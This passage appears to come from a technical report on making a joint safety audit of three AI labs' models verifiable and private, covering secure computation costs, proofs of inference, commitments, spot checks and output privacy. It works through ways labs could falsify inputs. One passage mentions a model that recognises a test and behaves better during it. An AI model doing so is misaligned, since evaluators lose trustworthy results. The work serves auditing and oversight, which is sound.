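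Their review covers 62 systems for running transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on hidden data. The largest ordinary model that any of them ran with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. That record dates from 2024 and still stood when the review's collection ended in July 2026. The largest public models have passed a trillion parameters. *Maverick* (September 2026) proposes to make private inference practical by delegating the model's matrix-vector multiplications, so the record may not last.

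Das and colleagues also project the cost for larger models from the published measurements. The table multiplies their times per token by 500,000.

| System | Per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 500,000 tokens | Per token, 70 billion parameters (projected) | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two servers and a dealer, online time only | 23–38 seconds | 4–7 months | 115 seconds | 1.8 years |
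| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, 32 queries at a time | 52 seconds | 10 months | 7.6 minutes | 7 years |
| PUMA: three servers | 164 seconds | 2.6 years | 27 minutes | 26 years |
| BumbleBee: two parties | 832 seconds | 13 years | 2.3 hours | 131 years |

Without encryption, a 70-billion-parameter model on a single machine with several graphics processors (GPUs) produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so the same job would take less than a day. With a 405-billion-parameter model, PUMA would take a projected 2.6 hours per token, or about 148 years for the whole job.

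The table does not rank its four systems. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results are directly comparable. The systems in the other pairs differ in what they hide, which parties must be trusted, which costs are counted or how they alter the model. All four systems in the table assume semi-honest parties.

### Years of machine time

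These totals assume that one set of servers processes all the prompts in sequence. But the 1,000 prompts are independent, so R could rent 1,000 sets of servers and give each set one prompt. PUMA would then finish with the 7-billion-parameter model in about 23 hours, using 3,000 servers. The 70-billion-parameter model would still take more than nine days, because the tokens of each answer have to be generated one after another.

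The five-year figure is therefore misleading as a waiting time, but the total work stays the same. It is about 2,800 server-days for the smaller model and about 77 server-years for the larger one. These figures are for one lab's model, and the audit has three. Models that reason at length before they answer may also write thousands of tokens per prompt instead of 500.

The volume of data would be harder to deal with. PUMA's servers exchange about 2.1 GB per token for the smaller model, or roughly a million GB for the whole test. The systems that Das and colleagues project for a 70-billion-parameter model would exchange 18 to 58 GB per token. Sending that much over an ordinary 100-megabit connection would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the processors are.

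SIGMA appears fastest in the table because its servers do much of the work beforehand. A trusted dealer gives them single-use secret keys for each pass through the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the keys for one pass total about 1.4 terabytes. Das and colleagues calculate that sending them over a fast local network would take around 20 minutes, ten times as long as the online computation. If the dealer had to send every key this way, SIGMA's time would rise from 1.8 years to about 21 years.

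Batching looks more promising for an audit. NEXUS needs about 28 minutes per token for a single query but 52 seconds per query when it processes 32 together. R has all 1,000 prompts at the start, whereas a chatbot user can't always wait for 31 others to send queries.

### The newest systems

Recent work has modestly reduced the running time and key sizes. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) replaces SIGMA's hand-written procedures for the non-linear steps, such as the one that turns attention scores into weights. These steps take far more computation on secret data than on ordinary data. The new system ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, with keys 20% to 24% smaller. If the same gains held at 70 billion parameters, the online time would fall from 1.8 years to between 1.2 and 1.5 years.

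Even the small models tested need many gigabytes of keys, which are prepared in advance. GPT-2, a model from 2019, took 1.07 seconds online for a 128-token input and used up 11.9 GB of keys. The larger GPT-Neo took 5.1 seconds and used 65.7 GB. The tests ran on two GPUs, one for each server. By default, the system treats the model's weights as public and hides only the input, which would suit an open-weight model but not A's, B's or C's.

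Zhao and Fang (2026) observe in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* that a few extreme values inside a model force the protocol to handle a very wide range of numbers. They put special tokens in front of the prompt so that the extreme values occur at known positions. An existing system took 170 seconds to process 64 tokens with Llama2-7B and 429 seconds to process 512, and their method was nearly twice as fast at 512 tokens. It requires two semi-honest parties and a trusted dealer, and it still takes minutes for a job that takes less than a second without encryption.

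Many of these systems save time by changing the model slightly. Of the 62 in the review, 40 approximate the model's calculations, 14 modify the model and 7 keep it exact. The loss of accuracy is often around 1%, which a translation service might accept. But in an audit, a small change could turn a borderline refusal into an answer, and R would be grading a model that the lab has never released. The parties would first need to compare the two versions on public prompts.

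### Malicious security for language models

Rival labs would want protection against parties that break the rules, and only 4 of the 62 systems offer it. One of the four is Mosformer, which uses three servers and withstands one that cheats. Cheng, Xia and colleagues, in *Mosformer*, ran the small version of GPT-2 on 64 tokens, with and without the checks against cheating:

| GPT-2, 64 input tokens, 1-gigabit local network | Online | Offline | Total |
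|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest | 9.7 seconds | 160 seconds | 170 seconds |
| Malicious | 39 seconds | 274 seconds | 313 seconds |

Malicious security makes the online phase four times as long but nearly doubles the total time, so a buyer can't infer one ratio from the other.

At 313 seconds per token, 500,000 tokens would take about five years. The early PUMA estimate was also five years, but for a model with about 50 times as many parameters. Much of the time is due to the network. A 5-gigabit connection cuts each pass to 72 seconds and the whole test to a little over a year. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model would need over an hour per token even on the faster network. This extrapolation is crude, and reusing work from earlier tokens could reduce the time, but the result is still far from practical.

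Mosformer also fails if two of its three servers collude. If A, B, C and R run the protocol themselves, the overhead is usually higher and grows quickly with the number of parties. *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which communication for the non-linear steps grows in proportion to the number of parties instead of its square. It reports running times up to 18.9 times shorter than those of earlier frameworks, including MP-SPDZ. This speedup matters, but private inference at 70 billion parameters has an overhead of a thousand to a hundred thousand times ordinary inference, mostly with weaker security. The slower growth in communication also helps less with four parties than with 16.

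For now, R can't realistically test a frontier model inside an MPC protocol. Running the model in an enclave is more practical because enclaves have the lowest overhead of the available methods.

### What a small grader would cost

Running only the grader inside the protocol is much closer to being practical. A grader that sorts answers into "failure" and "no failure" generates no text, so it needs one pass per answer instead of 500. It can also be far smaller than the models it grades.

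BERT-base, a text classifier with 110 million parameters, provides a rough estimate of the time and data needed. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it took 5.3 seconds in the online phase to process 512 tokens. At that rate, grading the three labs' combined 3,000 answers would take about four and a half hours. The servers would exchange 19 terabytes of data and use up more than 40 terabytes of keys. Public weights are acceptable here because all parties have to approve the grader anyway, but the system protects only against semi-honest servers.

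With Mosformer's malicious security, BERT-base takes 135 seconds to process 128 tokens on the faster network, including preparation. Each 500-token answer would have to be split into four pieces, so grading would take 12,000 passes and about 19 days. Ten sets of servers could finish in two days. Splitting answers could also make the grader miss a failure, for example when a harmful recipe starts in one piece and ends in another.

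A classifier this small would probably make more mistakes than the large language models that labs can run on their own machines. For a first audit, each lab could instead run the same large grader on its own model's answers and enter the verdicts into the joint computation. This takes fewer resources and is perhaps more accurate, but the labs would have to trust each other to run the agreed grader and enter its verdicts unaltered.

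## Checking that the inputs are true and complete

A lab that grades its own model's answers can change the verdicts before entering them, and no MPC protocol prevents this. Poddar and colleagues write of Senate that "we cannot control what data a party chooses to input". The protocol accepts any table it is given, as the trusted outsider T would. To rely on the result, R needs separate evidence that the tables are true and complete.

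### Thirty missing rows

C's model failed on 60 prompts. Suppose C deletes 30 of them from its list before entering it, and 6 of those 30 are among the 9 severe prompts on which all three models failed. The computation then returns 3 instead of 9. R had planned to open a joint investigation if the count was 5 or more, so it does not open one.

C's list passes all of Senate's checks. Every row satisfies the filter `failed = 1` because it is a real failure, the IDs are in order, and none repeats. The padding to 300 entries hides that the list has shrunk. The checks can't show that C supplied every row that satisfies the filter, because the circuit has no other record of C's failures to compare with the list.

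C could do this without knowing R's list or its rivals' results. If C deleted 30 of its 60 failures at random, it would have an even chance of removing at least five of the nine, which would bring the count below R's threshold. It could improve its odds by deleting the prompts that look most dangerous.

The parties can rule out missing rows by fixing the layout of the inputs. All three labs ran the same 1,000 prompts, so each can enter 1,000 verdicts in order of prompt ID, and R can enter 1,000 bits that mark the severe ones. A table with a gap then has the wrong length. This layout also makes the joins unnecessary. The circuit needs three AND gates per prompt and a counter, about 4,000 gates in all. (Joins are still necessary if the labs hold results for different prompts.)

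But C can now enter 0 for the 30 failures instead of leaving them out, and the count still falls to 3. The change affects C's legal position, not the cryptography, because C must now make 30 false statements instead of just omitting the failures, and it may find false statements harder to explain as a mistake.

### Who gains from a false input

In a sum, a lab can mislead the others at no cost to itself. If C enters 30 failures instead of 60, the announced total is 230. C adds the missing 30 back and is the only party that knows the true total, 260. Jiang (2007), in *Models for Privacy-Preserving Collaboration*, gives the formula for the mean of two numbers. If Bob enters y′ instead of y and the announced mean is μ′, he can calculate the true mean as

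μ = μ′ + (y − y′)/2

*Non-cooperative computation* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2005) examines when a party would resist this temptation. It assumes that each party wants above all to learn the correct result and, after that, to keep the others from learning it. For example, biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome need the whole sequence to publish, but each would rather be the sole author. The paper calls a function "non-cooperatively computable" if each party does best by telling the truth when the others do.

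For yes-or-no functions with independent inputs, they prove that this holds exactly when the function is neither reversible nor dominated. In a reversible function, changing one party's input always flips the result, so that party can lie and still recover the true result by flipping the one it receives. In a dominated function, some party can have an input that determines the result by itself, so a party with that input already knows the answer and loses nothing by lying.

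"Did an odd number of the three models fail on this prompt?" is reversible, because a lab that lies about its own model can flip the answer it receives to get the true one. "Did all three fail?" is dominated, because a single model that resisted the attack makes the answer no. If C's model resisted, C already knows the answer, and by entering a failure it can make the others believe in a shared weakness that doesn't exist. "Did at least two of them fail?" has neither defect, because a lab that lies about its own model can't be sure of the true answer.

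R's main count adds up 1,000 questions of this last type, but it still gives some protection against labs deleting their failures. If C deletes 30 rows and sees a result of 3, it knows only that the true count is between 3 and 33. A lab that wants to know how many weaknesses the industry shares would therefore lose the exact count by lying.

This incentive disappears if only R receives the result, but that arrangement best prevents a lab from seeing a bad result and then aborting. The parties therefore have to choose between giving the labs a reason to be truthful and preventing them from suppressing the result. Preventing suppression seems more valuable, because curiosity about the true count is probably a weak motive for a company with a product to sell.

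Payments could strengthen the motive to report truthfully. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that a small subsidy makes truth-telling the best choice for any yes-or-no function that isn't reversible. If the inputs are correlated, a small subsidy works for every yes-or-no function, because each party's report then carries some information about the others'. The labs' verdicts are surely correlated, since some prompts are hard for every model. But the subsidy can be small only because the parties in this theory care about nothing except information.

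Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, assume that nobody can verify private inputs and look for analyses in which honesty is still the best choice. Nix and Kantarciouglu (2012), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-Preserving Distributed Classification*, propose payments that depend only on the result of the joint analysis. This makes sense for a classifier, because the parties can test how well it works and bad data will usually make it worse. They have no such test for a count of shared failures, since a count of 3 looks just as plausible as a count of 9.

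A lab that wants to look safe has a simpler motive than any of these. It doesn't care whether it learns the true count, as long as the published one is low. (A lab could also choose false inputs in order to spy on a rival, which is a matter of what the output reveals.)

The damage one such lab can do depends on the query. In the pooled failure rate, C's 30 false verdicts lower the result from 8.7% to 7.7%. In the count of shared failures, a single lab can bring the answer down to zero, because a prompt counts only if all three labs report a failure. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of being honest, the chance that all three are is only 73%. A question such as "Has any lab crossed the loss limit?" is even more vulnerable, because if only one lab has crossed it, the answer depends entirely on that lab, which has the most reason to lie.

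### Tests on the data inside the protocol

The parties can have the protocol test each table before using it. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that does this, designed for organisations that train a model on their combined data. The system can check that every value lies in a given range, that an average is close to an expected figure, or that a whole distribution resembles a public one.

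Holmes saves time by doing most of this between two parties at a time. C can calculate statistics on its own table and prove them separately to A, B and R in zero knowledge, so the others learn nothing about the table except that the figures are correct. Only the small steps that combine several parties' figures need the full MPC protocol.

This creates an opening for C, which could prove things about one table and enter another in the computation. Holmes closes it with a short check. Suppose C's table contains the values x₁ to x_N. C first loads a random number r into both systems along with the table. The parties then jointly draw a random number β, and both systems must agree on

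ρ = r + x₁β + x₂β² + … + x_Nβ^N

The number r hides the sum. If the two tables differ anywhere, the two expressions are different polynomials and can agree for at most N values of β. In Holmes, β can take about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ values, so the chance of a false match for 1,000 verdicts is about 2 in 10¹⁶.

Each party also loads its data before the others reveal their tests, so it can't adjust the data to pass them. If it fakes a network failure and asks to start again, it has to use the data it loaded the first time.

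Holmes took 29 seconds to run all the checks in a test on bank marketing records with two parties, each with 41,188 records of 21 columns. It was 77 to 264 times as fast as running the same checks entirely in MPC, depending on the number of parties. The checks are therefore fast enough for tables of 1,000 verdicts.

The tests are much worse at detecting deliberate changes. Chang and colleagues simulated 40,000 values, assigned half to an imaginary cheater, and altered that half one value at a time by the smallest possible step. The data failed the most sensitive tests once about 5% of it was corrupt. It failed tests of the mean at around 10% and a test of the variance at about 13%.

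C's 30 false verdicts are 3% of its table. Changing a verdict from 1 to 0 is a larger step than those in the experiment, and the test could compare C's failure rate with its rate in an earlier audit. If the earlier rate was 6%, chance alone would move the number of failures in 1,000 prompts by about 7.5 in a typical run. A drop of 30 would stand out, but C could get the same drop by making its model safer. If C guesses well, it also needs only five changes to lower the count from 9 to 4, and no test of averages would detect five changed rows in 1,000.

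The tests are still worth running because they catch honest mistakes. A rule that no lab's failure rate may exceed 50% would have exposed the reversed coding that made C's model seem to fail 94% of the time. Holmes leaves the parties to choose the tests, and Chang and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose them. Each test also discloses whether the table passed, so the parties should agree on a short list of tests.

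### Committing before the query is known

To commit to its table, C attaches a long random number to it, runs both through a hash function and publishes the resulting hash. Nobody can work out the table from the hash, and C can't later find a different table that gives the same hash. When the audit runs, the circuit hashes C's input and aborts if the result doesn't match the published hash.

If C has to publish the hash before it learns the query, it can't tailor its table to that query. The method also prevents C from entering one table for the pooled rate and another for the shared count, which Senate can prevent only by merging both queries into one. SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes roughly 22,000 AND gates for every 512 bits, so hashing three labs' verdicts would add about 200,000 gates. That is far more than the count itself needs, but still a small circuit.

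A commitment shows only that the table hasn't changed since C published the hash. If C falsified the table before then, the commitment preserves the false version. So a commitment works best when C makes it early, before anyone at the company knows which results will be embarrassing. C could publish a hash every evening while the tests are running. C should also commit to the model's full answers, not just the verdicts, so that someone can regrade a sample later.

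*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* builds on this idea for monitoring data centres. The verifier first receives only signed hashes of the evidence, while the operator keeps the evidence itself. The verifier can later demand a random part of the evidence, which the operator enters into a secure environment that discloses only what both sides agreed on. The operator has to keep all of the evidence ready for inspection because it doesn't know which part the verifier will ask for.

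### Signatures from whoever ran the test

The parties could also have an outside evaluator produce the table. The evaluator would run the 1,000 prompts on C's model, grade the answers and add a digital signature that nobody else can forge. C would then enter the signed table, which it couldn't alter without invalidating the signature.

The evaluator should sign one commitment to the whole table rather than each row separately. If it signs each row, C can leave out the 30 worst rows, because the other 970 signatures remain valid. Signing one commitment also takes less computation, because anyone can verify the signature in public and the circuit only has to check the hash.

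R then has to trust the evaluator instead of C, and the evaluator sees every failure in C's table, which MPC was partly meant to prevent. But each lab can choose a different evaluator, so no single outsider sees all three tables. If C's evaluator already works inside the company, it also learns little that C would mind it knowing. Goyal and colleagues describe arrangements ranging from a few embedded evaluators, who have deep access, to many outside auditors, who are more independent but can see less. An embedded evaluator can sign a more informative table, but R may have more reason to doubt its independence.

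An evaluator who sends prompts over the internet can't see which model answers them, so the evaluator's signature can confirm what the answers were but not their source. An enclave could also sign the test run, if the hardware is trustworthy.

### Proving that a particular model gave the answers

A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need to trust the evaluator. In the scheme from *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), a developer commits to a model's private weights and then proves that this model reached a stated score on public test data. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further contact with the prover. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the model's architecture has to be public in this scheme, but the developer can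 "predict, then prove", delivering the answers immediately and the proofs later. ZkAudit, the protocol in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), also lets the developer prove that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset. The developer can then answer an auditor's questions about the weights or the dataset with further proofs.

In the joint audit, C would commit to its weights and supply a proof for each of the 1,000 prompts. R would notice if C skipped a prompt, and C could not replace a dangerous answer with a refusal. The answers could stay secret if each proof covered the grader as well as the model, linking the hidden answer to the verdict that C enters.

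Proofs avoid the main overhead of running a model inside an MPC protocol. C knows its own weights and the prompts, so it can run the model normally and prove the result afterwards. Proving used to take far too long for large models, and for some systems it still does. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2's smallest version on 32 processor threads, and 526 seconds for a larger version. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster.

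Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve as a way for providers to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents Sable and compares it with FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, builds on FlashProve and checks only a random sample of the computation.

| System | Model | What the measurement covers | Time on one GPU | Weights stay hidden |
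|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion active per token | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | About 3.7 minutes | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | Random samples from one response | 7.5 minutes | Yes |

Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6 cents. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable suits open-weight models but not those of A, B and C. FlashProve hides the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

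A prompt and a 500-token answer fit into one of FlashProve's windows. At its measured speed of 111 tokens per second, 1,000 windows would take about two and a half hours on a single GPU. Running a far smaller model on secret-shared data would take years of machine time. The FlashProve estimate is optimistic, though. By default, a proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard and possibly at a different speed. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens would also exceed the window.

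### What a proof of inference leaves open

FlashProve and Sable both replace the lab's model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and their proofs apply only to that version. They do this because ordinary models use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the hardware and on how many requests it processes together. On a test text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differs at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. As with the approximations that speed up inference under MPC, R would be auditing a close approximation of the product, unless C offers the whole-number version to its customers.

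Song avoids this problem by committing to the deployed model, including its number formats and hidden system prompt, and by allowing for normal rounding errors. After the response is complete, the system selects random parts of the computation and proves those. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, the chance that k samples catch it is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

The default is σ = 0.5 with 105 samples from each of three pools. With these settings, a response that is half bad passes the check on one pool with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so it remains very unlikely to pass even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts.

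These settings are meant to catch a provider that saves money by secretly running a cheaper model. A provider could get just under half of the tokens wrong in every response and still pass. Song acknowledges that the system doesn't cover a provider that does all the computation and then makes small changes to the output.

Auditors have to worry about cheating that changes only a few tokens. Suppose C's model would begin a harmful answer with "Sure", and C forces it to begin with "I can't" instead. The model will then most likely complete the refusal by itself. Only the first few tokens break the sampling rule, and the rest are genuine. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and still might not catch the change. An audit therefore needs to check every token, or at least the first ones.

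Some much faster methods reveal parts of the computation instead of proving it in zero knowledge. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and later reveals randomly chosen paths through the network. In the same paper's measurements, zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. But revealing a path also reveals the weights along it. With *VeriLLM* (2025), anyone who has the model can re-run the computation at unpredictable positions and compare the results with committed values. A lab might allow either method for a reviewer on its own premises, but probably not for its rivals.

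All these methods prove something about the model whose weights C committed to. They can't show that C committed to the right one.

### Spot checks and penalties

R can get much of the benefit of a proof by checking a few rows by hand. After C has committed to its answers and verdicts, R picks prompts at random, and C has to show the original answers to R's reviewer, who grades them again. To check that C hasn't invented the answers, the reviewer can watch C rerun the prompts. Outputs may vary between runs, so C should record the random seed, software, hardware and batch size (the number of requests processed together). C can then usually reproduce an answer bit for bit.

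If 30 of the 1,000 verdicts are false, 50 checks have a 79% chance of finding at least one, and 100 checks have a 96% chance. If C has changed only five verdicts, 100 checks have a 41% chance of finding at least one, and R would need about 450 checks to reach 95%.

R can do better by drawing all 100 checks from its 300 severe prompts, the rows that matter most. If the five false verdicts are among those 300, the chance of finding at least one rises from 41% to 87%. However, C learns 100 entries of R's secret list. This does not harm the current audit if the checks take place after the computation, but R would have to replace those prompts before the next audit.

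The penalty has to make up for the cases that R misses. If cheating is worth 10 million dollars to C and R catches it 41% of the time, the fine must exceed about 24 million dollars. If R catches it 87% of the time, 11.5 million is enough. In practice, publishing the finding may hurt a lab more than a fine. Each audit agreement should define cheating, because reviewers will disagree with some honest verdicts. One such disagreement in 100 rows is weak evidence of cheating, but an answer that doesn't match its commitment is hard to explain innocently.

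Spot checks reduce input privacy slightly because they let R's reviewer see some of C's failures. Most labs could probably accept this for 100 prompts out of 1,000 if the reviewer reports only the number of wrong verdicts. The only new cryptography that spot checks need is the commitment, so they are the most realistic choice for a first audit.

### The model that customers use

Even a true table describes only the model that C tested. C might test a cautious version and sell a more permissive one, or switch on an extra filter during the audit. A commitment to the weights helps only if R can link it to the product. With a system like FlashProve, R could open an ordinary customer account, collect some responses at unannounced times and demand proofs that they came from the committed model.

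R can also test the product without C's cooperation. Suppose C entered a failure rate of 3% but the true rate is 6%. R sends 200 comparable prompts through ordinary accounts and sees 12 failures, while C's table implies about 6. If the table were true, 12 or more failures would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. R should write new prompts, because C knows the 1,000 in the bank and could recognise them. The test also covers filters and system prompts, since R receives exactly what customers receive. But R can't test a model this way if C uses it only internally.

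A developer can cheat in a subtler way by answering an awkward query with the model's real response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers and trained a detector that saw varying amounts of each model's internals. The detector's success depended most on how much it could see, and seeing the early layers helped most. The finding may not carry over to language models, which are much larger, but it suggests that an auditor who sees only the outputs would struggle to detect the substitution.

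The hardest case is a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it, even though the lab is honest. The tested and deployed weights are identical, every proof is valid and every verdict in the table is true. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that tests of inputs and outputs can't capture everything a model might do in use, and that evaluators should also examine its internal workings. Prompts that look like ordinary traffic would also help. Both are changes to how the labs and R test the models, and the protocol that adds up the verdicts can't help with either.

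### Two precedents among competing organisations

Competing organisations have pooled sensitive data by secure computation, and two projects in the Boston area resemble the proposed audit. In one, the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a public-private partnership, worked with Boston University to measure the city's gender wage gap from employers' payrolls. In the other, researchers at MIT built SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), which companies use to compare their security measures and their losses from cyberattacks.

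| | Boston wage-gap study | SCRAM pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 69 employers with about 112,600 employees in the 2016 round | Six large companies |
| Statistic | Total pay and headcount by gender, ethnicity and job category | Adoption rates of 171 security measures; losses from 49 incidents, by the measure that failed |
| Method | Secret sharing through a web page | Encryption that lets a server add up data it can't read; the companies decrypt the result together |
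| Support for the inputs | Job categories that employers already used in federal reports; a form that flagged likely mistakes | A common list of security measures; answers from companies that wanted a benchmark |

Neither project had cryptographic proof that the inputs were true. An employer could have understated its wage gap, and a company could have left out its worst breach. Because both statistics are sums, a participant that lied could then have privately corrected the result for its own false input.

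The organisers relied on the participants having little to gain from lying. The participants had volunteered, and nobody published a figure for any single organisation. A false answer would also have spoiled a benchmark that the companies in SCRAM wanted. The Boston employers already kept the necessary records for payroll and for the government, so falsifying the input would have meant departing from figures that other people in the company knew and used.

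Honest mistakes were the greater danger in the wage study, so it used a simple form and automatic warnings. The labs could do the same with almost no extra effort.

The other conditions are harder to reproduce. R would open an investigation if the count reached five, which might lead to a lab losing customers or facing new rules. The labs can at least use existing records, by entering the test results their managers saw when they decided to release the model. To enter false results, C would then have to deceive its own management or find employees willing to keep two sets of results, and any of them could later tell R.

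## Deciding what the result may reveal

Even if every table is genuine and the protocol has no flaws, the result can reveal what the labs wanted to hide. Poddar and colleagues warn that a query result may leak information about the data behind it, and they leave the parties to choose what to release. To choose well, the parties have to work out what each of them could infer by combining the result with its own table, earlier results and public information.

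### Subtraction

As in the first worked sum, a lab can subtract its own count from the published total of 260, and two labs that share their counts can work out the third's. A can also work out C's 60 failures without B's cooperation if B has published its failure rate on the same bank of prompts.

A second total can do the same damage. Suppose C disagrees with the others about the grading rule, and A, B and R repeat the count without C. The new total is 200, so anyone who has seen both totals can work out that C had 60 failures. C's veto doesn't help, because the second run never uses C's table. Before the first run, C has to get the others to promise not to publish a total for a smaller group.

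Later audits raise the same problem. If A is the only lab to replace its model before the next audit, and the total falls from 260 to 215, everyone learns that A's new model fails on 45 fewer prompts.

The labs can look for such leaks by treating each published total as an equation. The two runs above give a + b + c = 260 and a + b = 200, so c = 60. Before approving a new query, each lab should add it to the list of earlier ones and check whether an outsider could work out the lab's count, and whether a rival could do so by also using the rival's own count. Having f withhold only the revealing answers doesn't solve the problem. A pooled total of 0 reveals that every lab's count is 0, but if f publishes every total except 0, a missing total reveals the same thing.

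### A table with one failure in it

A can learn much more if it chooses its input for the purpose. Suppose everyone sees the answer to the main query, the number of severe prompts that defeat all three models. A wants to know about prompt 0412, so it enters a table in which 0412 is the only failure. If the count is 1, A knows that B's and C's models both fail on 0412 and that R considers the prompt severe. A has found an attack that works on both rivals and one entry on R's secret list. (If the count is 0, A can't tell which of the three conditions failed.)

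Malicious security doesn't prevent this, because A could give the trusted outsider T the same table and draw the same conclusion from T's announcement.

A could search the whole bank by repeating the run. It first enters 500 of the 1,000 prompts as failures. If the count is above 0, those 500 include at least one severe prompt that defeats both rivals. Otherwise, A tries the other 500. By halving the set each time, A finds one such prompt in about ten runs.

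A weighted query leaks R's list in more detail. Suppose f adds up R's severity weights over all failures. If A runs it twice and changes one verdict from 0 to 1 between runs, the score rises by exactly that prompt's weight.

Minimum sizes are a weak defence. If f rejects any table with fewer than 20 failures, A can pad one prompt with 19 others that it is sure B's or C's model resists, such as crude jailbreaks that stopped working years ago, and the count is still 0 or 1. The minimum length for R's list has the same weakness, because R can pad one interesting prompt with 299 that it expects at least one model to resist.

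A minimum on the output works better. If f returns "fewer than 5" for any count below 5, A can learn about a fifth prompt only if it already has four that it knows are severe and defeat all three models. R loses little, because it planned to act only on counts of 5 or more.

Having the labs commit to their tables before they know the query helps more, because the search by halving needs a different table for each run. The spot checks that catch a lab lying to look safe also catch this kind of spying. If 0412 is one of A's 120 real failures, A's table contains 119 false verdicts, and 25 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. R should make these checks before anyone sees the result, because A would keep what it learned even if it were penalized.

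The parties should also fix the list of queries in advance and run each one once. This stops A from searching, but a lab can still subtract its own figures from a single total, even when all the tables are honest.

### Count, threshold or ranking

The parties can also reduce the leak by releasing less, or by releasing it to fewer people.

| Release rule | Result in the running example | What A can infer | What R can do with it |
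|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count, to everyone | 9 | B's and C's models each fail on at least 9 severe prompts, all of them among A's own 120 failures | Judge the size of the problem and follow it over time |
| Threshold bit, to everyone | "5 or more" | The same, but with 5 instead of 9 | Decide whether to open a joint investigation |
| Ranking by number of failures, to everyone | C best, then B, then A | B and C each have fewer than 120 failures | See which lab does worst, but not whether the labs share a weakness |
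| Exact count, to R only | R sees 9 | Nothing until R acts or publishes | The same as with the exact count |

The threshold bit suits R's decision, which depends only on whether the count reaches 5, but R can't use it to tell a count of 5 from a count of 150. The bit protects the count only if the threshold stays fixed. If each run uses a new threshold, nine yes-or-no answers are enough to find any count from 0 to 300.

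Even a one-bit result can disclose several inputs. If the answer to "Has any lab crossed the loss limit?" is no, everyone learns that none of the three labs has crossed it.

A ranking contains no figures, but customers and journalists would probably care about it more than any count. It also reveals more when combined with other results. B can subtract its own 80 failures from the total of 260 to learn that A and C have 180 between them. If B also learns from the ranking that C has fewer failures than B, it can work out that A has between 101 and 180. The order can also depend on the grader. B would come first under the stricter rule that would give C 110 failures instead of 60.

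Giving the count only to R already looked like the best defence against a lab that sees a bad result and aborts. It also stops A from subtracting and from probing its rivals, unless A and R work together. The labs still learn something from what R does next, because opening a joint investigation tells them that the count was at least 5. The agreement should therefore state what R may publish, and when. (A release rule also can't limit any legal power R has to demand the tables themselves.)

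To investigate, though, R will need to know which prompts defeat all three models, not just how many. The parties could write f so that it gives R the prompt IDs only if the count is 5 or more. R would then learn nine failures of each lab's model if there is a shared problem, and none otherwise. R could pass the IDs on to the labs so that they can repair their models, but each lab would then know nine attacks that work on its rivals' models.

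### How much noise hides a row, and how much hides a lab

Checking a result for particular inferences can miss others. Differential privacy limits all of them at once by adding random noise to the result. Bluemke and colleagues call it the main technical tool for output privacy, because it puts a strict upper limit on the chance that anyone can reconstruct a data point.

Let M be a randomised computation, and let D and D′ be two versions of the data that differ only in the thing the parties want to hide. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

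P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A small ε (epsilon) means that the two versions produce any given result with nearly the same probability, so someone who sees the result learns little about which version is real. At ε = 1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If a rival thought there was a 50% chance that A's model fails on prompt 0412, the result could raise that estimate to at most 73% or lower it to no less than 27%.

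The usual way to protect a count is to add a random number z from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at 0 and the density

(1/2b) · e^(−|z|/b), with b = Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most the count can change between D and D′. The noise has a standard deviation, or typical size, of √2 · b.

If the parties want to hide a single row, Δ is 1, because one verdict changes the count by at most 1. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A published count of 10 then has a density of 0.184 if the true count is 9 and 0.068 if it is 8. The ratio of these densities is e, the largest the definition allows at this ε.

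R can tolerate this much noise. A true count of 9 would come out below 5 in about 0.9% of runs. But a true count of 4 would come out at 5 or more in 18% of runs, so R should treat results near the threshold with some caution.

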